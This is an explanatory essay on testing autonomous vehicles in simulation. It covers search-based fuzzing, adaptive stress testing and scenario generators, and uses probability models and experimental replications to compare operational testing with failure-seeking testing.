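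Two additions make the search more thorough. When the program finds a near miss, it pauses the main search and tries many small variations on that scenario. After five rounds without improvement, it starts again elsewhere. It generates 1,000 random candidates, compares their cars' paths with every path it has already tried, and keeps the most different ones. It does this without running the simulator.

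In 20 hours the search found 13 crashes, more than random manoeuvres produced in the same time. Li and colleagues sorted them into five types:

| What the other cars did | What Apollo did |
|---|---|
| One overtook, cut in close and slowed down | Did not predict the cut-in and braked too late |
| One of two slow cars sped up while Apollo was overtaking both | Kept to its original path between the lanes and hit the other car |
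| One drifted slowly in from the next lane | Put its speed at 0 when it was 4.56 m/s, or tried to overtake across its path |
| One ran into a stationary car and stopped dead | Had too little room to stop |
| Two drove side by side | Registered them as one car in the next lane and kept accelerating |

The last type, in which Apollo mistook two cars for one, shows that a search, unlike a list, can find a fault without anyone having to suspect it first. The program calculated the score from the cars' true positions while all of Apollo, including its perception software, was running, so a fault anywhere in Apollo could lower the score. In Hollander's terms this was probably an unexpected bug, and a danger score was enough to guide the search to it.

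Li and colleagues ran the search for another 180 hours and found 46 more crashes, all of the same five types. They take this as a sign that the search had already found every type of crash it was going to find. But it covered only two road layouts, a few manoeuvres and one definition of danger, so Apollo may have had faults beyond these five that would appear only with, for example, a pedestrian, rain or a roundabout.

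A danger score also guides the search only if runs similar to a failing one score as more dangerous than the rest. The highway pilot from earlier mishandles any cut-in during its first three seconds in control, but a cut-in after four seconds may be no closer to a crash than one after forty. The scores would then not lead the program towards the start of the run, and it would find the failure only by chance.

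*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, distinguishes triggering conditions from safety-critical situations. A triggering condition, such as glare, makes part of the system malfunction, and a safety-critical situation, such as a short distance to the car in front, turns the malfunction into harm. If glare hides the car ahead for one camera frame, the tracking software will usually fill in the missing position, and the distance between the cars doesn't change. A search that scores only distance then gives the test no higher score for including glare, so it may discard the glare even though the same malfunction could cause a crash at a shorter distance. Scoring distance also doesn't help find a vehicle that runs a red light on an empty road.

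### Looking for the most likely failure

The score in AV-FUZZER does not reflect how often drivers behave like the simulated cars. Adaptive stress testing adds that information. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method from earlier work on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Its example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at up to 25 mph.

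The search program controls everything random in the simulation. At each time step it chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how large the errors in the car's sensor readings are. If s stands for the state of the simulation, a for the program's choices and E for the set of states that count as failures, the problem is:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

The condition on the right requires the run to end in a failure, as in any search for bugs. The probability P on the left comes from a model of ordinary behaviour, as in the simulation of expected driving. Together they define the most likely way for the vehicle to fail. A crash in which a pedestrian walks normally therefore ranks above one in which the pedestrian sprints and swerves. Fuzzing by danger score alone would rank the two equally.

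The program learns by trial and error to minimize its total penalty. A run that ends without a collision adds a penalty of at least 10,000 points, and more if the pedestrian finished far from the car. The distance therefore guides the search much as δ does in AV-FUZZER. At every step before a collision, the program also receives a smaller penalty that increases as its choices become less typical. In the model, pedestrians on average keep walking straight ahead at a steady speed, and moving sideways is less typical than speeding up or slowing down.

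In one set-up, the most likely crash involved almost no unusual behaviour, with a total penalty of only 1.7. The pedestrian crossed normally, and the car hit them because its software ignored anybody who had not yet stepped into the road. When the pedestrian started two metres farther forward, they had to turn towards the car for a crash to happen, and the penalty was 62. Koren and colleagues blame the car for the first crash and the pedestrian for the second. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal definition of blame.

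Their penalty is a rough substitute for probability. It adds up log(1 + M) over the steps, where M is how unusual a step is, measured in standard deviations. For example, a pedestrian might make one movement of five standard deviations, or five movements of one standard deviation each. Under the bell curve in their model, the five small movements are over 20,000 times as likely. But their penalty is about 3.5, compared with 1.8 for the single large movement, so the program would favor the large one. A later version, in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019), adds up M itself, which makes the two penalties equal. The "most likely" failure that either version returns may therefore not be the most likely one, even under its own model.

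The later version also avoids the earlier program's need for a separate search from each set of starting conditions. The crossing has five starting quantities, including the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, so trying just four values of each would take 1,024 searches. Koren and Kochenderfer instead train one program on starting conditions drawn at random from the whole range, so what it learns from a car 30 metres away also helps with a car 40 metres away.

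Adaptive stress testing uses the expected distribution to rank individual failures but doesn't add up their probabilities, so the most likely failure may not come from the bug that causes the most failures. Suppose one failure region contains ten runs, each with a probability of one in a million, and another contains 10,000 runs, each with a probability of one in 10 million. Adaptive stress testing would return a run from the first region, because each of its runs is ten times as likely. But the vehicle would fail 100 times as often in the second region, in 1 in 1,000 runs rather than 1 in 100,000.

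This method uses a traffic model and a definition of failure to skew the tests. It can find failures that nobody listed, if the model can produce them, but it will tend to miss failures if the model sets their probability too low. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real pedestrians might react to the car's position or be distracted, and their model includes neither possibility. The search would treat a distracted pedestrian stopping in the middle of the road as very unlikely, though such pedestrians are common enough.

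### Writing the distribution down

All these methods need a precise statement of which scenarios are possible. Engineers can write one in a scenario language, which suits either kind of testing. In SCENIC, which Viswanadha and colleagues used to test a later version of Apollo, an engineer could write that the gap in the cut-in is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 10 metres. About 44% of the tests would then start with a gap of less than 5 metres. Changing one line could raise that share to 90%, and replacing the line with frequencies from recordings would turn the same program into a simulation of expected driving.

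Engineers can also combine small scenarios into larger ones. They might write one program for a junction and another for a pedestrian, and have the software start each at a suitable point in the drive. As the ego vehicle approaches a junction, the software creates the cars for that scenario, runs it and then removes them. This is a convenient way to carry out Hollander's mixing procedure, and it can reveal problems that appear only when one situation follows another. Foretellix's own language, M-SDL, describes coverage goals as well as scenarios, according to the company statement in EDACafe's *Foretellix and VIRES Collaborate to Improve the Effectiveness of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

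Once a program defines the range of scenarios, the tester must choose how to sample from it. Viswanadha and colleagues compared a method that spreads tests evenly with one that also concentrates them where earlier tests failed. For each method, they estimated the distance from the most isolated untested point to the nearest test. This distance was larger with the failure-focused method in all eight scenarios where they could measure it. When Apollo was following another car, the distance was 5.2 with that method and 1.2 with the even one. They ran only 50 to 80 tests of each kind, so longer runs might have narrowed the difference. Even so, running more tests near one failure leaves fewer for finding a separate failure elsewhere.

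### Generators that learn from traffic and crash reports

Much recent work uses language models to choose or write the scenarios. In *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024) put one inside a search loop. The model receives an earlier scenario, the test results and some expert advice, and proposes a harder scenario. The simulator runs the new scenario, and the results go into the next request.

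Unlike random changes, such a model can use general knowledge about what makes driving difficult, but its answers tend towards common patterns. Xu and colleagues found it hard to get the model to produce a value such as 51.7 rather than a round number such as 50. It could therefore keep missing a failure that occurs only between 51 and 52. To address this, they let the program switch to small random changes when a scenario already looks promising, much as AV-FUZZER does after a near miss.

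Other researchers start from reports of real crashes, which supply details that an engineer might not think of. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) gives a language model the written summary and diagram of a crash and has it write a program in an extended version of SCENIC. An engineer can read and correct the program before any test runs, which is useful because language models may add details that aren't in the report and often make mistakes in the strict grammar of scenario languages. The pipeline uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

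Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SG-CADVLM*, also work from crash reports and try to keep the model closer to what the report contains. They classed 88.1% of the resulting scenarios as critical or high-risk, against 31.2% for the comparison methods. These percentages measure how dangerous the scenarios were, not how many bugs they revealed, since a thousand versions of the same dangerous junction may all reveal the same fault, or none.

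Crash reports are also biased, because most describe accidents between human drivers, who get tired, drink and look at their phones. A human driver is unlikely to mistake two cars side by side for one car in the next lane, so a tester working from human crashes has little reason to try that arrangement.

Diffusion models learn from recorded traffic instead. They start with random noise and refine it in small steps into plausible paths for all the vehicles. Without guidance, they mostly produce ordinary driving, so researchers have to steer them towards dangerous situations. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), one language model first drives the ego vehicle and an attacking vehicle, and a second one checks the result. A diffusion model then regenerates the paths of all the vehicles around key points from that drive.

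In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate an engineer's description of a danger into signal temporal logic, an exact notation for how quantities change over time. For example, the statement could be that the gap falls below 5 metres at some moment in the first five seconds. The notation also provides a measure of how far a scenario is from satisfying the statement. If the smallest gap in that period is 8 metres, the scenario misses by 3 metres, and if it is 3.5 metres, the scenario passes by 1.5 metres. The program then looks for the smallest change to the diffusion model's traffic that makes the statement true.

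The order of the changes matters because, if the program adjusts both cars at once, the requirement that the ego vehicle stay safe can push the attacking car away and prevent the cut-in. Zeng and colleagues therefore move the attacking car first, while the ego vehicle continues without reacting. They then fix the attacker's path and work out how the ego vehicle could respond. In their cut-in example, the ego vehicle brakes at 2.8 m/s², which shows that the crash was avoidable.

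Their method produced at least one valid scenario from written descriptions for 11 of the 16 kinds of pre-crash situation that public data could represent. It produced no valid scenario for the other five, so a clear description is not always enough. The method changes only how vehicles move, so by itself it can test how the software plans a path but not whether the cameras and radar work. Such a test would not reveal Apollo's mistake with the two cars side by side, because the planning software would receive the correct position of each car.

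## Does finding more failures make the vehicle safer?

Testing makes a vehicle safer only when engineers fix the bugs it finds, and the gain from each fix depends on how often that bug would have caused a failure on the road. One testing method can therefore find more failures than another and still leave the vehicle more dangerous.

Early comparisons of testing methods mostly asked which method was more likely to find at least one failure. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) instead compared methods by how likely the program is to fail after engineers have fixed every bug the tests revealed. They call testing "operational" when the tester draws tests from the expected distribution and "debug" when the tester looks for failures. Their model applies to any program, and other researchers later adapted it to vehicles.

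### One failure region

Take a program with a single failure region, which an operational test hits with probability q and a debug test with probability d. If at least one of T tests hits the region, engineers fix the bug and the program never fails again. If all T tests miss, the program still fails with probability q. The average failure probability after testing is therefore:

- operational testing: q(1 − q)^T
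- debug testing: q(1 − d)^T

Debug testing is better if d is greater than q, and worse if d is smaller. Suppose a bug affects one scenario in 10,000 (q), and the tester's guesses raise each test's chance of hitting it to one in 1,000 (d). A thousand operational tests then reduce the average failure probability by about 10%, while a thousand debug tests reduce it by 63%.

In that comparison, both testers run the same number of tests. If the same money buys N operational tests or M debug tests, and q and d are small, debug testing is better when dM > qN. In the example, debug testing is worse once a debug test costs more than ten times as much as an operational one.

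### Many failure regions

With several failure regions, region i adds q_i to the failure probability if every test missed it, and nothing if a test hit it. The averages add up to:

- operational testing: Σ q_i(1 − q_i)^T
- debug testing: Σ q_i(1 − d_i)^T

Debug testing is certain to be better if d_i is greater than q_i for every region. Frankl and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, and suspect that testers who trust their intuition usually believe something like it.

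If it doesn't hold, the result depends on which bugs the tester is good at finding. Suppose one bug causes ten times as many failures as another, and each debug test has a 10% chance of finding one or the other, which the tester can divide between them. With 11 tests, the best choice is to put the whole 10% on the frequent bug. With 101 tests, the best split is about 6.1% for the frequent bug and 3.9% for the other. With 1,001 tests, it is nearly even, because the tester will almost certainly find the frequent bug anyway. A tester who can run only a few tests should therefore target the bugs that would cause the most failures, if the tester has any idea which those are.

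### The debugger's nightmare

Debug testers can also be much better at finding failures and still do little good. Imagine a vehicle with one serious bug that makes it fail in one scenario out of 1,000, and 100 trivial bugs that each affect one scenario in 10 million. The debug tester is equally good at finding all of them, with a detection rate of one in 10,000 for each. These numbers are invented, but the formulas above give the results:

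| | Before testing | After 2,000 operational tests | After 2,000 debug tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of bugs found | 0 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Failures per million scenarios | 1,010 | 145 | 827 |

The debug-tested vehicle fails almost six times as often as the other one, because its serious bug is probably still there. Yet a manager who counted fixed bugs would think the debug tester had done 20 times as much good. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

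How likely this is in practice depends on how much the bugs differ in how often they cause failures. The usual evidence is still Adams's 1984 analysis of problem reports from large IBM systems. In his table, as reprinted in Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), about a third of the bugs would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao and colleagues cite the analysis as showing that over 60% were such "5,000-year bugs", but the share passes 60% only if one adds the next class, whose bugs each cause a failure about once in 1,600 years.

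The correction hardly weakens the argument. These are Adams's estimates for one of the nine IBM products, with a last column calculated from the other two:

| Average time for one bug to cause a failure | Share of bugs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
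| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Fixing every bug in the two rarest classes would remove 63% of the bugs but only 2.4% of the failures, while fixing only the two most frequent classes would remove 1.9% of the bugs and about two-thirds of the failures.

Bug frequencies in driving software may not have the same spread as those in the mainframe software of the early 1980s. Rare bugs also matter more in a large fleet. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they accumulate about 4,200 years of driving every year, so a bug that appears once in 5,000 years of driving would appear somewhere in the fleet about every 14 months. Fixing that bug before one that appears a thousand times as often would still be a poor use of time, unless the rare bug did far more harm each time.

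### When the better method changes

Frankl and colleagues also looked for the reverse case, in which operational testing is more likely to find a failure but debug testing leaves the program more reliable. They found an example, though they admit it looks contrived.

Their program has 20 failure regions, each in a separate part of the input range. For a vehicle, each part could be one logical scenario. One bug has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other 19 have a rate of 1 in 10,000 each, for a total failure probability of 0.0029. The debug tester runs the same number of tests in each part. In the part with the frequent bug, 5% of the tests hit it. The 19 rarer bugs are subtle, and only 1 in 100,000 tests in each of their parts hits the bug there.

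With 400 tests, the debug tester runs 20 in the part that contains the frequent bug. The chance that all 20 miss it is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, and the rarer bugs almost certainly remain. The average failure probability after testing is therefore 0.36 × 0.001 + 0.0019, or 0.00226. The operational tester has a 67% chance of missing the frequent bug but sometimes finds a rarer one, so its average failure probability is 0.00250.

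| Tests | Failure probability, operational testing | Failure probability, debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.00250 | 0.00226 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

After 400 tests, the operational tester is slightly more likely to have seen a failure (69% versus 64%), but the debug-tested program is about 10% less likely to fail. The two methods do equally well at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, the operational tester has found the frequent bug and about 12 of the rarer ones, while the debug tester has usually found only the frequent one.

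The early advantage is small, and its size depends on carefully chosen numbers. The reversal is more important, because it can happen whenever debug testers are good at finding some bugs and bad at finding others. They can't tell when they have passed the crossover, since its position depends on the bugs they haven't found. Frankl and colleagues add that with three groups of bugs, debug testing could be better at first, then worse, then better again.

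### Average results and bad luck

All these figures are averages, which can hide a large chance of a bad result. Another example from Frankl and colleagues has one bug with a failure rate of 0.01 and five with a rate of 0.001 each. The testers have six tests to reduce the total failure rate from 0.015 to 0.01 or less, so they have to find either the large bug or all five small ones. The debug tester aims one test at each bug, but the test aimed at the large bug has only a 1% chance of finding it.

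If the other five tests are certain to hit their targets, debug testing always reaches the goal. If each has a 70% chance, debug testing reaches the goal 18% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, it reaches the goal 4% of the time, compared with 6% for six operational tests, even though the debug tests still hit the small bugs 500 times as often as operational tests would. Debug testing is still slightly better on average in this last case, but a tester who has to reach the goal would do better with operational testing.

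The tester's job is harder in practice because nobody knows in advance which bugs the developers made. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) models this situation. Its main example has 10 possible large bugs, each with a failure rate of 1 in 500 and a 10% chance of being in the program. It also has 20 possible small bugs, each with a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 and a 90% chance of being there. Each debug test has about a 1 in 7,400 chance of hitting any given bug that is present, large or small.

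At the start, both kinds of test are about equally likely to find a failure (0.24% for operational and 0.26% for debug). But the first operational test reduces the average failure rate about 13 times as much, because any bug it finds is probably large. Later the operational tester runs out of large bugs, and the debug tester catches up. After 16,384 tests, each method has reduced the average failure rate from 0.24% to 0.026%.

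About 10% of the debug-tested programs still contain at least one large bug at that point, while almost none of the operationally tested ones do. After twice as many tests, the average for debug testing is less than a sixth of the average for operational testing. But 1.2% of the debug-tested programs still have a large bug, and these fail about as often as an average program did before any testing.

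A company that develops hundreds of small programs might accept the large bug in 1.2% of them in return for the better average. The trade-off is worse for a carmaker because every car in the fleet usually runs the same software, and if that software is among the 1.2%, all the cars have the large bug.

Pizza and Strigini then imagine an almost ideal debug tester, who knows every place where a bug might be and needs only one test to check each. This tester doesn't know which of the possible bugs are present or how often they would cause failures. With 52 places to check, debug testing removes every bug after 52 tests, but operational testing is better on average for the first 39. The example has unrealistically few places and very high failure rates. A real vehicle has far more places where a bug might be than anyone can check, so its testers would always have to choose which ones to check.

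Pizza and Strigini conjecture that operational testing usually gives more predictable results, but these examples don't prove it. They think the advantage disappears only if debug testing is consistently better at finding every possible failure region.

### From programs to vehicles

Zhao and colleagues apply the model to autonomous vehicles by treating each concrete scenario as one test. Mile-based testing, on roads or in a simulator, corresponds to operational testing, because a vehicle that covers enough miles encounters scenarios in roughly their expected proportions. Scenario-based testing, in which engineers choose a set of logical scenarios and run some concrete versions of each, corresponds to debug testing, with each logical scenario as one part of the input range.

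They measure safety by the probability of failure per scenario, meaning the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from the expected distribution. If the logical scenarios cover the whole operational design domain without overlapping, this is:

θ = Σ θ_i Op_i

Op_i is the share of driving that belongs to logical scenario i, and θ_i is the probability of failure within it. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor cares about. If cut-ins make up 5% of all scenarios and the vehicle fails in one cut-in out of 1,000, cut-ins contribute 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000.

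For a vehicle with one failure region, mile-based testing leaves an average failure probability of q(1 − q)^t after t scenarios. If the scenario-based tester runs t_i tests in logical scenario i, each with probability d_i of revealing the bug, the average is q times the product of (1 − d_i)^t_i over all logical scenarios. Some bugs, such as a camera fault that makes the vehicle overlook objects anywhere, are spread over all the logical scenarios. As before, if the chance of revealing such a bug is the same in each, scenario-based testing is better only if that chance is greater than q.

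Other bugs occur in only one logical scenario. Zhao and colleagues assume that the engineers divide their tests equally among n logical scenarios and don't know where within the scenario the vehicle fails. Scenario-based testing is then better if the scenario with the bug makes up less than 1/n of real driving, and worse if it makes up more.

Suppose there are 100 logical scenarios and 10,000 tests, and the vehicle fails in 1% of the concrete versions of one scenario. That scenario could be a junction with broken traffic lights, which makes up 0.1% of driving, or following another car, which makes up 20%:

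| Scenario with the bug | Tests in it, mile-based | Tests in it, scenario-based | Failures left per million scenarios, mile-based | Failures left per million scenarios, scenario-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken traffic lights | 10 | 100 | 9 | 4 |
| Following a car | 2,000 | 100 | Almost 0 | 730 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is superior in general, because scenario-based testing is better with the broken lights and mile-based testing is better with the car ahead. But choosing scenario-based testing avoids only about five failures per million scenarios with the broken lights, while it allows about 730 more with the car ahead. This difference supports Hollander's advice to begin with ordinary driving and turn to rare situations once developers have fixed the frequent bugs.

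This comparison is algebraic and uses no vehicle data. It covers only one failure region, so the debugger's nightmare can't occur. The formulas also assume that the simulator is accurate, although Zhao and colleagues propose a separate measure of how closely simulated failure rates match real ones.

### If fixes, checkers and costs are imperfect

The model of Frankl and colleagues assumes that a fix removes the whole failure region and causes no new failures. They chose this assumption for simplicity and consider it unrealistic in many cases. For example, a debug tester may find that the software brakes late when another vehicle cuts in less than 5 metres ahead, and make it react earlier only to those cut-ins, even though the same bug also affects wider gaps at higher speeds. An operational tester might see the bug in a more typical form and fix it more completely, or might have less idea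 of the cause. The model assumes both testers would make the same repair.

New bugs introduced by repairs are a greater problem. Littlewood points out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Suppose a repair removes a bug with a failure rate of 1 in 10 million but has a 1% chance of adding one with a rate of 1 in 10,000. On average, the repair adds 1 in a million to the failure rate, ten times what it removes. In the debugger's nightmare, fixing 18 bugs of this kind would therefore make the vehicle worse on average. The same 1% risk would hardly matter when fixing the bug that causes a failure in one of every thousand scenarios.

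The model also assumes that the tester notices every failure. Missing half of the failures in both kinds of test would halve both q and d, so the rule for a single region would stay the same. A debug tester often has an advantage in detecting failures, because a test designed around a cut-in can include a checker with criteria for a good reaction to a cut-in, while an operational tester has to judge whatever situations occur. But a checker written for cut-ins may miss a strange manoeuvre after the cut-in is over, so the operational tester could have the advantage instead.

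The comparison changes more clearly when failures differ in severity. Frankl and colleagues count only how often a bug causes failures, and suggest applying their model separately to each level of harm. Suppose one bug causes a scraped bumper in 1 scenario out of 10,000 and another kills somebody in 1 out of a million. If a death counts as much as 1,000 scrapes, the fatal bug does ten times as much harm, but any one operational test is 100 times less likely to reveal it. This is a strong reason to skew vehicle tests towards situations that can kill.

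Costs could favour either method. Pizza and Strigini expect them to favour operational testing, because testers can automate more of it and reach the same reliability with fewer fixes. In a driving simulator, a search program can also generate debug tests automatically, so a test may cost about the same to run under either method. The difference in the cost of fixing bugs remains. In the nightmare example, the debug tester gives the engineers 18 bugs to repair and the operational tester gives them at most one or two.

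A search such as AV-FUZZER also breaks the assumption that tests are independent. Its detection rate changes from run to run, so one fixed d can't describe it. After a near miss the rate may rise sharply, but if the search keeps returning to the same place, the rate for bugs elsewhere falls to zero.

### Very reliable vehicles

The case for debug testing is strongest when failures are already extremely rare. A million operational tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a bug with a failure rate of 1 in a billion. If debug testers can raise the chance per test to 1 in 100,000, they will almost certainly find it in the same number of tests. Frankl and colleagues therefore think only debug testing has any hope of improving such a system further.

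Littlewood gives an example of how slowly testing and repair come to improve reliability. As engineers tested and repaired a command and control system, a statistical model estimated the average time to its next failure. The estimate was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, and 1,054 seconds after 130 failures and 74,364 seconds. Total testing time had grown almost 12 times, but the estimate had grown less than four times. Littlewood reports similar results for every data set that researchers at his centre had analysed. Large bugs usually appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it brings less benefit.

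Debug testing doesn't guarantee a safer vehicle either. The testers may aim at the wrong places, or find bugs so rare that fixing them is pointless. Even if they succeed, they can't show it with the same tests, because a long run without a failure could mean that the vehicle is extremely safe or that the tests have missed its remaining faults. Frankl and colleagues argue that only operational testing could show that debug testing had succeeded, and that the amount required would be infeasible.

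For cars, this applies to fatal crashes, but scrapes and minor collisions are common enough that operational testing can keep finding their causes for some time.

### Using both

In the model, testers can combine the two methods. In the main example from Pizza and Strigini, 16,384 tests of either kind leave an average failure rate of about 0.00026. By the same formulas, 2,000 operational tests and 14,384 debug tests would leave a rate of about 0.000055, almost five times lower. The operational tests would remove nearly all the large bugs, and the debug tests would then find the small ones much faster than more operational tests would.

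The order doesn't affect that average, but engineers who start with operational tests will fix the most frequent failures first. Running more operational tests at the end would help them estimate how reliable the final version is.

A mixture also gives some protection against bad guesses. If 40% of the tests come from the expected distribution, each test is on average at least 40% as likely to find any given bug as it would be in purely operational testing. Using only debug tests guarantees no such minimum.

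Later researchers have looked for better ways to combine testing methods. *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013) proposes a strategy meant to reach the high reliability that is difficult to achieve with operational testing, and evaluates it with probability calculations and simulation. *Hybrid Is Better* (Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) argues that coverage can improve operational testing and that knowledge of expected use can improve coverage-driven testing. It also states that testers still lack clear guidelines on how best to combine methods.

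Without such guidelines, developers can at least measure how their own tests perform. Frankl and colleagues recommend spending some money on comparing debug tests with operational ones instead of relying on testers' self-assessments. For a vehicle, engineers could use recorded traffic to estimate how often the conditions behind each newly found bug occur. If almost every bug needs conditions the fleet will rarely meet, and none would cause serious harm, the team should move some of its tests back to ordinary driving.

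## Which kind of testing finds more in experiments?

One way to compare testing methods is to plant known bugs in the software and count how many each method reveals. Hawkins and Alexander (2019) did this with their own small driving program in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*. Each test was a road map with junctions, parked cars and moving traffic. The car had to reach a target without hitting anything, leaving the road or straying across the centre line. To control exactly how the simulation worked, they built it with MASON, a library for simulating many interacting agents, instead of using a more complete vehicle simulator. Both the car and its world were therefore simple.

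The researchers planted seven bugs, one at a time. One halved the distance at which the car could detect road markings, and another made the car check for obstacles only in the direction it was facing while overtaking.

The researchers chose tests to cover different combinations of three distances: from the start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Each distance had six levels, which made 216 combinations. The program generated 20,000 random maps but ran only those that filled an empty combination, about 170 in all. The random tester had the same computing time and ran every map it generated. It ran 218 maps on average, which filled only 78 combinations.

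Both methods found all seven bugs. Over five repetitions, maps chosen for coverage revealed an average of 5.05 bugs each, and random maps revealed 4.50. However, the coverage maps had longer journeys and took more time to run. Multiplying these averages by the number of maps gives about 860 detections for the coverage tests and 980 for the random ones, so random testing revealed bugs slightly more often per hour.

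The bugs were too easy to find for the experiment to separate the methods. Hawkins and Alexander had prepared 20 but kept only these seven, because the car had an accident in about a third of its runs even without a planted bug, and the effects of subtler bugs would have been hard to distinguish from those accidents. A fifth of the random maps revealed all seven. The coverage tests had their clearest advantage with the two overtaking bugs, probably because a car on a long journey overtakes more often. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to be more useful when the software is mature and the bugs are harder to find.

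### Searches on larger driving systems

Skewed testing found many more failures in experiments on larger systems. Li and colleagues compared AV-FUZZER with adaptive stress testing and with a program that gave the surrounding cars random manoeuvres, using Apollo 3.5 in the LGSVL simulator. Each program had ten hours on a motorway and ten on a city street, enough for about 330 runs. AV-FUZZER produced 13 crashes, adaptive stress testing five and the random program one. After 200 hours, AV-FUZZER had found five types of crash, adaptive stress testing two and the random program one.

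AV-FUZZER tries variations on each near miss, so the 13 crashes are not independent, and the number of crash types is better evidence than the number of crashes. The random program made about 3,300 runs in 200 hours without producing any of the other four types. By the rule for failure-free driving (3 divided by the number of runs), each of those types probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,100 random runs.

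In *DriveFuzz*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Their program changes the traffic, the weather and the grip of the road, and favours scenarios in which the car drives badly, for example by braking hard or skidding. They compared it with a version that made its changes without considering driving quality. Each ran three times for six hours, starting from the same scenario. The original program found an average of 19 failures, compared with ten for the version that ignored driving quality.

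All 19 came from just three bugs, and the starting scenario had already revealed one of them. Kim and colleagues do not say how many bugs the blind version found. Their comparison therefore shows that guidance produced more failures, but not that it found more bugs. (In a week of testing on two driving systems and the simulator itself, DriveFuzz found 34 bugs, but that total has no random result beside it.)

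More recent tools show similar advantages. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes a tool that tests the planning part of the driving software. Over seven hours, the tool found ten distinct bugs and random inputs found four. Random inputs found nothing new after the third hour, while the tool was still finding bugs near the end. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a tool that concentrates its tests where it predicts trouble. It produced failures at a rate 129% higher than random testing across two driving neural networks, InterFuser and TransFuser, and 37% higher for TransFuser alone. These percentages count all failures, whatever their cause.

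### An advantage that disappeared

Haq and colleagues (2023) reported that their tool MORLOT found more failures in TransFuser than random testing did. MORLOT learns by trial and error how to change the traffic and weather so that the car breaks one of six requirements, such as staying in its lane or not hitting a pedestrian. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in CARLA. They used the same three short routes, gave each method four hours per search and ran 20 searches on each route.

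In the original code they found a setting, at first undocumented, that controlled how the program detected collisions. By default, the random tester could not use the simulator's collision sensors and had to rely on calculated distances. When the car hit something, the calculated distance often stayed slightly above zero, so the program didn't count the collision. MORLOT did not have this problem. The average number of violations per search shows how much the setting mattered:

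| Route | MORLOT | Random, without collision sensors | Random, with collision sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

With the sensors on, MORLOT was no better than random testing. On the left turn, the random tester recorded no collisions with the car in front in any of its 20 searches without sensors, but an average of 9.2 per search with them.

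Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the learning program. They gave it one goal instead of six and replaced its table of situations with a neural network that could handle continuous values such as speed. The new version outperformed random testing, so learning from earlier runs can help, but the original program's advantage came from how it counted collisions. In the AV-FUZZER, DriveFuzz and SafePlanner comparisons, each tool's developers also set up the random tester, so independent replications would be valuable too.

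Competitions between tools could provide more neutral comparisons, but recent ones have covered narrower problems. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes a 2023 competition in which the tools had to design a two-lane road across a flat grass field that would make a car leave its lane. The car failed if more than 95% of it was outside the lane. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which five tools selected tests from an existing set rather than generating new ones.

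*Drivora* (2026) offers a common platform for running search methods on different driving systems, including newer ones built on models that process both images and language. In one demonstration, one of these newer systems stood still for a long time because it had mistaken a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. The paper presents only demonstrations, with a systematic comparison planned.

### How many different failures did they find?

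The number of failed runs is a poor measure of the number of bugs. AV-FUZZER's 59 crashes in 200 hours belonged to five types, and DriveFuzz's 19 failures came from three bugs. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports 1,000 DriveFuzz runs, of which 169 failed. The car ran a red light in 150 of the failed runs, left its lane in 76, crashed in 23 and got stuck in ten, and many runs contained more than one of these failures. A single bug could account for all 150 red-light failures, since one that Kim and colleagues found in Autoware made the software ignore traffic lights everywhere.

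Automatic labels also contain errors. In *Bug2Scenario*, a manual check of the 169 failures contradicted the recorded labels in 13 cases and was inconclusive in 19 others.

Sorting failures by what went wrong on the road can still miscount the bugs behind them. Kim and colleagues found a bug in CARLA's own driving agent that caused collisions in some scenarios and lane departures in others, so a count by symptom would include it twice. About three-quarters of their 34 bugs caused collisions, and the same count would treat all of those as one. The MORLOT experiment has a similar limit because it counts how many of the six requirements the car broke. Two collisions with a pedestrian would count once, even if one came from late detection and the other from weak braking.

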